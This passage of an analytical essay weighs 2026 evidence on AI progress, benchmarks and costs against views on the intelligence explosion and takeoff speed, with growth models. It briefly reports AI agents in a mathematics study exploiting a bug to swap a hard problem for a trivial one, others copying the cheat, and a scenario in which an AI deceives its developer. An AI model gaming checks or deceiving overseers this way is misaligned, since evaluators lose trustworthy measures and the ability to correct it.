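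ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote down the rules as logic and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. A language model can therefore build a model of a small, tidy world it has never seen. But LeCun's argument is mainly about the physical world, where sensor data is noisy and hard to predict, so puzzle games are weak evidence about it. Robots are better evidence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive, but sorting parts in an orderly factory is still far from coping with an unfamiliar house.

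### New mathematics

LeCun also says that language models mimic the structure of human language and don't know facts. If this meant that they could only recombine what people have written, they would fail at problems that nobody has solved. The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence against this version of the argument.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude has been checked the most thoroughly. It consists of 175,187 modules of Lean code, about 17 million lines. Such a proof could fail if the code proves an easier statement than the real one, or if the checking program misses an error. Two independent comparison tools showed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that every module compiles and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's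 three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Several other checkers also accepted the proof, and Mint reports that two of them have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not all the broader versions of the conjecture. Its official status is less settled than the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that by early December the institute hadn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, because it wrote the rules before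 such AI existed. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, which may make it easier to understand.

Other results have weaker support. OpenAI announced in September that an AI model had solved another Clay problem, on the equations of fluid flow. When HeadTopics published *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* in November, the proof OpenAI had announced appeared correct to mathematicians, but they hadn't fully vetted it. Zvi also lists an Anthropic proof that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ (an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem), but he mentions no outside check.

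Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat what people have written. But a person chose the problem and the approach, so the proof is much weaker evidence that AI can decide what is worth working on. A more recent OpenAI paper may contain a new theory rather than a solution to an existing problem, though Zvi, in *AI #197*, reports a dispute over whether it should have cited earlier work.

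### Rising costs

These results can be expensive. OpenAI's effort on the fluid equations involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. The resource argument is based on costs like these and doesn't depend on what language models can do in principle.

AI companies have historically increased the computing power behind their models, or compute, by three to four times a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, warns that continuing this after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. For example, if compute grows 3.5 times a year while its price falls by 30% a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $36 billion in four years. If companies run short of money before they reach AGI, progress should slow considerably.

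Progress may also slow earlier. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. At 50% success, it doubled about every seven months before 2024 and about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025. "METR Time Horizons" suggests that much of this acceleration came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. At first this used little compute, so expanding it added little to the total. Increasing it tenfold makes a training run only 9% bigger if it starts at 1% of the run's compute, but 5.5 times as big if it starts at half. The essay therefore predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027.

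The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar forecast for a different reason. He argues that recent gains came mainly from letting models compute for longer on each answer, which makes every use more expensive, and he expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

By late 2026, progress had not clearly slowed on tasks that a computer can grade. METR's update of November 2026 found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from 37 benchmarks, has grown about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in spring 2026, on that faster trend. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead on the index had changed hands 17 times since February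 2024 and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

AI companies have continued to release new models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within ten days in November. By Anthropic's own figures, its Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and costs users a fifth less than Fable 5.1. Zvi, however, found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but worse in many practical ways.

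The resource argument could still be right, because companies may be paying more for the same pace. Todd points out that Mythos cost about five times more to use than earlier models, so it may be about five times larger. If so, Anthropic brought progress forward through an increase in size that it can't repeat every few months. He also notes that the price of renting AI chips rose by 30% in four months, after previously falling by around 30% a year.

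METR has tried to measure cost directly with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. It tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above those budgets people were better value, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The two most recent models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, did best, so newer ones might well do better.

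However, progress doesn't come only from spending more. Compute grew no faster in 2024 and 2025 than before, but models' time horizons doubled more quickly, and after two years they were about ten times longer than they would have been on the old trend. Companies had found a better way to use the compute they had. They might find another, and even if spending levelled off, they would go on making models and chips more efficient. The resource argument is therefore a good reason to expect progress to slow at some point, but a weaker one to expect it to stop. How much it slows depends partly on whether AI research itself has diminishing returns.

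### What benchmarks leave out

Many forecasts of rapid progress rest on METR's time horizon. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences between METR's tasks and real work, which METR itself had acknowledged. Programs score every task automatically, the AI never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a model that fails at tidy tasks will probably fail at messy ones too. The time horizon is better understood as a rough upper limit on what a model can do in a real job.

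The time-horizon measure is also imprecise for the most capable models. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little evidence of its upper limit. Todd's estimate of 40 hours for Mythos exceeds even the longest task, which took people about 30 hours. METR said in May that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. The apparent acceleration of early 2026 could therefore have been noise.

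Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks are steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This correction doesn't clearly help the sceptics. Lee gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that increase falls in the easy range. The increase from 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours took only 14 months and falls entirely in the harder range. If Fithian is right, the graph exaggerates early progress more than recent progress.

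Data from real workplaces are stronger evidence against the forecasts. Naam compares the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the "AI 2027" scenario would predict. Four months is a short period, and Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has published less detail. But the slow growth is consistent with the measurement argument that benchmark performance rises faster than usefulness at work.

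### The best reply, and how well it holds up

A defender of the limits view can accept nearly every result from 2026 and still expect a stall. AI has improved most in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check millions of answers quickly. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it might take years to find out whether the choice was good. The defender can also argue that steady progress has depended on rapidly growing inputs, so we can infer little from it about what will happen when the inputs stop growing.

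METR tested the part about judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he wasn't surprised.

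This is good evidence for a gap between checkable work and judgement, but much weaker evidence that the gap will last, because it comes from one round of tests. In March 2026 someone could have cited ARC-AGI-3 in the same way, since no leading model scored even 1%. There are also anecdotes of improvement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Zvi quotes, says Google's newest models choose valuable things to highlight when they analyse an experiment, and sometimes suggest further work she hadn't thought of. She still finds it very hard to get good prose out of any model.

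ARC-AGI-3 also shows that the line between the two kinds of work isn't fixed. A computer can score the games automatically, but the model has to discover the goal for itself, which used to look like a matter of judgement. AI companies can make thousands of similar games to train on. The limits view is right only if there are important kinds of work that nobody can turn into gradable practice and that models don't learn by practising something else. This might be true of research taste or management, but nobody has demonstrated it.

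The point about inputs is logically correct, and past progress cannot rule out a later stall. But it gives no date or level of ability, so no result could disprove it. Ord's forecast is more useful because it can be tested in 2027.

The evidence is already strong enough to reject some versions of the limits view. Language models can do more than reproduce what people have written, and they can figure out how small, unfamiliar environments work without being given instructions. People who concluded from GPT-5's disappointing release in 2025 that progress had stopped were also wrong.

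The claims about continual learning and the physical world have not been refuted. A system built on a language model would refute them if it learned an unfamiliar job over several months, kept what it had learned without engineers retraining it, and did the same in unpredictable physical environments. The prediction of a slowdown from 2027 would fail if abilities kept growing at the present rate for several years after spending on compute levelled off, or if companies reached AGI first. The measurement argument would be much weaker if models improved as fast on tasks experts have to judge as on tasks a computer can mark, and if the figures from real workplaces rose as well.

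## The intelligence explosion and the dispute over its speed

The intelligence-explosion view depends on AI taking over AI research. Much of that research is programming and mathematics, where AI has improved most. But the argument behind the view is much older than language models.

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an "explosion" would occur once a machine was good enough to design an even better machine. He gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument runs roughly as follows:

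1. Designing machines is a mental task.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", so it could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and the process would repeat.

Good concluded that machines would far surpass human intelligence, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

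Given Good's definition, it is hard to deny that such a machine could design better machines, but it is much less clear that repeated redesign would lead to an explosion. If the first redesign improved a machine by 10 points on some scale and each later one added half as much as the last, the total gain would never exceed 20 points. Even large gains would come slowly if each redesign needed a new chip factory that took three years to build. Good's argument therefore needs the further premise that successive redesigns continue to produce large gains quickly.

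Modern versions of the argument also start with a less capable machine. Good assumed one that was better than people at everything, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume only that it is good at AI research and expect the other abilities to follow.

### Effort and difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the missing premise into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it as:

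Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, so if effort triples while recalcitrance doubles, intelligence grows one and a half times as fast. A smarter system can contribute more effort to its own development, but an intelligence explosion follows only if effort grows faster than recalcitrance, which depends on the returns to research.

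The formula is less exact than it looks because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked whether a faster computer is twice as smart because it computes twice as many square roots, or only slightly smarter because it predicts the weather a few days further ahead. The same machine could seem to improve explosively on one scale and steadily on another.

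Bostrom distinguishes three speeds for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. By this standard, most of today's dramatic forecasts describe a moderate takeoff.

He expected low recalcitrance partly because he thought a human-level AI could make quick gains from resources nobody had yet exploited, for instance by reading the internet at great speed. Readers in the discussion objected that developers would have used such easy gains long before AI reached human level. This objection has held up well. AI companies trained their models on vast amounts of internet text when the models were still barely coherent, and they have bought enormous amounts of computing power. A sudden jump would now have to come from somewhere else, most likely from AI doing AI research.

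### A sudden jump or a steady climb

People who expect AI to transform the world have long disagreed about how suddenly it will do so. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.

Yudkowsky expected a local jump, in which one project's system starts to improve itself and soon outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson expected the gains to come from many people and firms, each building on the others' work. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's picture to the Industrial Revolution, when gears led to steam engines and then to railways over several decades.

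Whether one AI project could outpace the rest depends largely on what intelligence is made of. One project could get far ahead if a few deep insights unlock most of it, but if it consists of thousands of separate skills and tools, no single project is likely to find them all first. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky examined how fast a system would grow by reinvesting its intelligence in itself, and called this an open problem.

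The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later gave a different argument for the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He observed that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI first, which would already transform the world. He expected AI to make the world economy grow by perhaps 50% a year before it reached 100%, with years, rather than months or decades, between the two.

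In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, AI has large effects sooner than in a fast one, because weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones arrive. On Yudkowsky's view, economic growth could stay close to normal until the world changes abruptly.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan as ours, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our technology. A fairly small change in design apparently produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as possible, so they should find the intermediate versions that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still shows that such jumps are possible, and that developers might come across one before weaker systems have had time to spread.

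He also argues that steady improvement can have sudden effects. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because trials and approval take up most of the time, but AI that could get past those obstacles would change a lot.

Christiano's argument seems strongest for abilities that companies can sell, because companies have a strong incentive to release a slightly worse version early. The steady succession of rival language models fits this pattern well. The argument is weaker for abilities that are worth little until they are complete. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

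### How fast "slow" is

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in n years means average annual growth of 2^(1/n) − 1, which is about 19% for four years and 100% for one year.

The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. Even at 5%, about the pace of the boom after the Second World War, doubling takes 14 years. Doubling in four years would take annual growth of about 19%, more than six times today's rate, and world output has never grown that fast for four years. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be far more dramatic than the normal-technology view allows.

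Before he wrote "AI 2027", Kokotajlo applied the test to the past. He searched estimates of world output going back to prehistory for times when output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many, and found only two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier 4,000-year period. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around when agriculture began, without having doubled in any earlier 24,000-year period. The records are sparse, especially for the earlier case, but on these figures a fast takeoff would be a sharper acceleration than any in the last 5,000 years.

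World output may be a poor measure of AI progress, however. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and have no major effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. Suppose AI starts at 0.2% of world output and its contribution grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output would grow by about 5% in the first year and 20% in the second, and would more than double in the third. At the start of that third year, it would be only about a third higher than four years earlier. Output would therefore double in one year without first having doubled over four, which counts as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, even though AI's contribution grew at the same rate throughout.

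Other measures avoid this problem by tracking what AI can do. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, about a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, reports an estimate of about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them. In Davidson's model, the last stages go fastest even without a sudden insight, because early systems speed up AI research a little and later ones do most of it.

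### The ladder in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is the best-known recent version of the intelligence-explosion view. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its best models mainly to develop the next ones.

| Step | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the programming of the company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | Skill at tasks that computers can grade carries over to long, messy projects |
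| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human researchers, including choosing experiments | Late summer 2027 | AI can learn research judgement, and waiting for experiments doesn't use up the time saved |
| Superintelligence | Nearly every mental task, far better than the best humans | Around the end of 2027 | Better AI research soon produces better abilities everywhere, and further gains don't become too hard |

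The scenario estimates how long human researchers would need for each step, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work. It estimates that an automated coder would make algorithmic progress about five times as fast, and a superhuman researcher about 25 times as fast. Five years of human research would then take one year with the automated coder and about ten weeks with the superhuman researcher.

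The method makes the forecast easy to criticise piece by piece. Someone might accept that AI will do all the programming at an AI company in 2027 but think this would speed up research by 50% rather than fivefold. The remaining steps would then take years instead of months. Each step also supplies the extra speed for the next, so an early delay pushes back everything after it.

The scenario has two endings, depending on whether the company slows down when it finds evidence that its AI is deceiving it. The endings are more about who keeps control than about how fast AI improves.

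### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought examine how superintelligence might change the world outside the laboratory. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less, and they distinguish the intelligence explosion from the technological and industrial explosions that might follow it.

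If a century of technological progress took place in a decade, a new law that takes three years to pass would come into force after the equivalent of 30 years of technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that societies might have to make decisions about new weapons, digital minds or resources in space in quick succession, and that some of these decisions would be hard to reverse. They also think people can't leave all these problems for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve, since some will arise before it exists.

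Their argument doesn't require one company to pull ahead overnight. It would also hold if AI improved as gradually as Christiano expects, as long as AI could substitute for a great deal of human research. The argument is weakest on how research becomes working technology. Ten times as many good ideas about medicine wouldn't shorten a five-year clinical trial, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect adoption to take even longer. The "century of progress" might therefore be more evident in what researchers know than in what hospitals and factories use.

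### Routes and obstacles

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from Google DeepMind, examines the same transition to artificial superintelligence (ASI). To count as an ASI in the paper, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should probably need a tenth of the time or less.

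They describe four routes from human-level AI to such a system: more computing power and data, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. More than one could operate at once. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these increase "effective compute" about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, it would grow ten-billionfold in ten years. Companies could then run enormous numbers of human-level systems, which might be superintelligent together even if none was individually.

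An AI can also improve itself without rewriting its own code. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by repeatedly training on its own games, while its basic design stayed fixed. A language model might similarly produce good proofs or programs for its successor to learn from. Groups of agents could specialise and use the effort they save to grow further.

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles, three of which resemble the limits view: data may run out, costs may rise too fast, and neural networks may be the wrong approach. They also consider that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Human researchers take years to train, but if the number of AI researchers a company could run for the same money grew tenfold each year, it could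 run 18 times as many after little more than a year. This would solve the shortage of researchers, but not the cost of their experiments.

The sixth obstacle, evaluation, may be the most awkward for self-improvement. An AI that trains its successor needs a way to tell whether the successor is better, and that check must still work when people can no longer judge the answers. In a study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents were trying to prove hard mathematical conjectures when one found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some objected and tried to alert the organisers but had no power to stop the cheating. A self-improvement loop with such a flaw would produce AIs that are better at passing the test but no better at mathematics.

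The remaining obstacles are an "abstraction barrier" (the possibility that AI trained on human concepts can't form truly new ones) and a deliberate slowdown by governments or the public. The team doesn't say which obstacles will matter, and concludes only that continued acceleration can't be ruled out, which is equally compatible with a plateau. But they consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would make hardly any difference.

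### Is research one ability?

Research involves thinking of ideas, choosing which to test, writing the code, running the experiment and deciding what the result means, but Good treated machine design as a single mental task. In METR's November tests, models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless, which suggests that AI can be very good at code and still poor at other parts of research.

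If programming takes up half of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. If AI does the same for 90% of the work, the project can go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Early automation will therefore tend to disappoint, while automating the last few percent could make an enormous difference. This could produce something like the jump Yudkowsky predicts without any sudden leap in ability. However, the last few percent may also be the hardest to automate and could take years.

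AI might not need judgement as good as a top researcher's if testing an idea costs only a few dollars, because it can try a thousand mediocre ideas and keep the best. Choosing badly is much more serious when each test costs millions, so whether research behaves like one ability depends partly on the price of experiments.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed have to wait for experiments, which tend to get larger as research advances. If a full-scale training run takes three months and uses all of a company's chips, the company can complete only four a year, however quickly its AI thinks.

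More thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. A better researcher notices that an old result already answers the question, tests an idea on a small model first, or stops a hopeless run after a day. AI could also write more efficient code, which would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. These reductions could be large, but small models sometimes mislead, so researchers still have to check their conclusions at full scale.

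Outside software, the limits are stricter. The team considers a modern model trained only on science from before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation, which people developed through centuries of observation and argument. The example is a good reason to doubt that thought alone would be enough to form new concepts, but it doesn't prove that AI can't form them, especially if it can run its own experiments.

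An explosion confined to software is therefore more plausible than one that also depends on new chips, robots or medicines. Even the software version needs enough computing power to run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

### Does it matter who is first?

Yudkowsky's local jump requires the leader to get far ahead before anyone catches up. The median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index is now only about seven weeks, which seems to favour Hanson. But if an intelligence explosion made progress 25 times faster, a seven-week lead would be worth over three years of progress at the normal pace.

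A rival that reached the same point seven weeks later would speed up too. The leader would be far ahead, but only temporarily, and how much this mattered would depend on what it could do in that time, such as gain a decisive strategic advantage. Public rankings are also an imperfect guide to who is ahead, because the systems that matter most for self-improvement may be internal ones that a company hasn't released.

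A company can also lose its lead through theft. In "AI 2027", China steals one of OpenBrain's advanced models before the automated coder arrives, and a Chinese company stays only months behind. "AI 2027" therefore predicts an explosion without assuming that the first company has no close rivals. If several companies automated their research within weeks of each other, Hanson would be right that the gains are widely spread, but the takeoff could still be much faster than he expected.

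## The mathematics of AI improving AI

Bostrom's formula is hard to put numbers into because intelligence has no agreed unit. Economists avoid this problem by measuring something narrower, the computing power an AI system needs to reach a given level of ability. Software efficiency is the inverse of that amount. If a company trains an equally good model with half the computing power, its software efficiency has doubled.

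Efficiency has grown quickly even with people doing most of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. That pace might change a great deal once AI systems do the research, because they get cheaper to run as efficiency rises.

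### The growth equation

Most recent work adapts a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate. For AI, the central equation is:

Growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

- A is software efficiency.
- R is research effort, the amount of research going on at a given time.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive research is.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they get in each other's way.
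- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time efficiency doubles, the same effort produces about 30% less growth.

The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. When research and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down whenever β is above zero, so a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. AI researchers could remove this dependence. If a company has a fixed stock of chips, C, and its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on them. Research effort is then C × A, and the equation becomes:

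Growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and A's growth rate increases as A rises. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is below 1, A keeps rising, but its growth rate declines.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this is really a model of a labour explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also spend its effort on becoming more intelligent. (He uses the letter r for the power of A in a related equation, so his values differ from the ones here, but growth starts to accelerate at 1 on both definitions.)

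### A worked example

Suppose λ is 1, research effort is proportional to A, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. After each doubling, the company has twice as much research effort, but ideas are 2^(1/r) times as hard to find. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes 6 months, the next ones take 4.2, 3, 2.1 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, so the total time grows without limit.

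| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings (months) | Months until A is 32 times higher | Months until A is about 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 17 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 6, 5.6, 5.3, 5 | 27 | 46 |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 6, 6.5, 7, 7.6 | 35 | 87 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | 44 | 148 |

With r = 2, the model's efficiency becomes infinite after about 20 months, but real efficiency would not. The seventeenth doubling would take less than a day, which leaves hardly any time to train and test anything. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite this way. The model can still be useful if it describes part of the growth in efficiency better than a simple exponential does.

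Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes only a modest difference in the first few years. Efficiency rises 32-fold in 27 months if r is 1.1 and in 35 months if r is 0.9. Showing that r is slightly below 1 therefore rules out a runaway process, but not a few years of very fast progress. Nor does an r slightly above 1 imply a quick runaway. If r were 1.05, the series would have a finite sum, but it would be more than 15 years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that a loop only just strong enough to explode might take many decades to do so.

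Duplicated work also lengthens the timetable. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1 and r stays at 2, the series adds up to about 38 months instead of 20.

### Harder ideas and fast growth

If ideas are getting harder to find, β is above zero, but r can still be above 1. The runaway case requires β to be smaller than λ.

Computer chips are a good example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues found rising research effort and falling research productivity everywhere they looked. They estimated that the number of chip researchers had grown eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for 45 years, it doubled about 22 times, or about five times for each doubling of research effort. That makes r roughly 5, far above 1, even though chip research got much harder.

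This shows that the common slogan about ideas can't settle the argument on its own, because it describes only the direction in which difficulty changes, while r depends on how fast difficulty changes compared with research effort. Even so, chips may not set off a fast explosion, because new factories take years to build.

### When AI does only part of the work

So far the example has assumed that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI does a share p of the work at s times the normal speed, while the rest takes as long as before. Then:

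Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work on a project ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. If AI did 80% of the work at that speed, the project would still run only about 4.6 times faster. Patel's own forecast is far more dramatic because he assumes AI will match the best human researchers at the entire job.

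Bottlenecks also weaken the feedback loop. In the earlier example with r = 2, a 10% rise in efficiency makes further ideas about 5% harder to find. When AI works no faster than people, a 10% rise in its speed increases total research effort by almost 8%, so growth accelerates. Once AI does its 80% of the work four times as fast as people would, the remaining human work takes up half the time. A further 10% rise in AI speed then adds only about 5% to research effort, which only offsets the greater difficulty of finding ideas. Beyond that point growth slows, even though the same value of r would have led to an explosion with full automation.

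This assumes that AI's share stays at 80%. If it rose to 95% at the same tenfold speed, the overall speed-up would almost double, from 3.6 to 6.9. Davidson and colleagues find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the drag from bottlenecks. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over new tasks relative to how quickly it speeds up on the tasks it already does.

Cunningham and colleagues expect that uneven automation could produce "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI finds ways to reduce the compute needed for only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Some software also has limited room for improvement. Code that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can at most double its performance. In either case, progress could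 speed up impressively for a while and then stall, even if the speed-up was measured correctly.

They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones needed in most of the economy. A loop of AI improving AI could run on narrow abilities alone. AI might then become enormously better at optimising code, and much better at mathematics, while improving slowly at messier work. This is a weaker outcome than "AI 2027" predicts.

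### Researchers and computing power

Experiments are the bottleneck that people argue about most. How much they would hold back AI researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A standard formula for combining the two is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here L is research labour and E is the compute available for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The halves mean that the two matter equally at first. (When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E.) If labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, the results differ enormously:

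| σ | Research effort after a hundredfold rise in labour | Ceiling if labour grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times higher | None |
| 1 | 10 times higher | None |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times higher | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times higher | 1.26 times |

When σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for missing experiments, and the loop approaches its full strength as labour grows. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually stops growth from accelerating, however high r is. The previous section's formula for partly automated work is the case where σ is 0.5.

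A value of exactly 1 would also make an explosion harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of all research costs is the same, doubling labour raises research effort by only about 26%, and r would have to exceed 3 for growth to accelerate. This probably overstates the difficulty, because more efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips.

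Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies respond to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The available data are also poor. Companies publish their total number of employees but not how many are researchers, and it isn't clear whether larger models require larger experiments.

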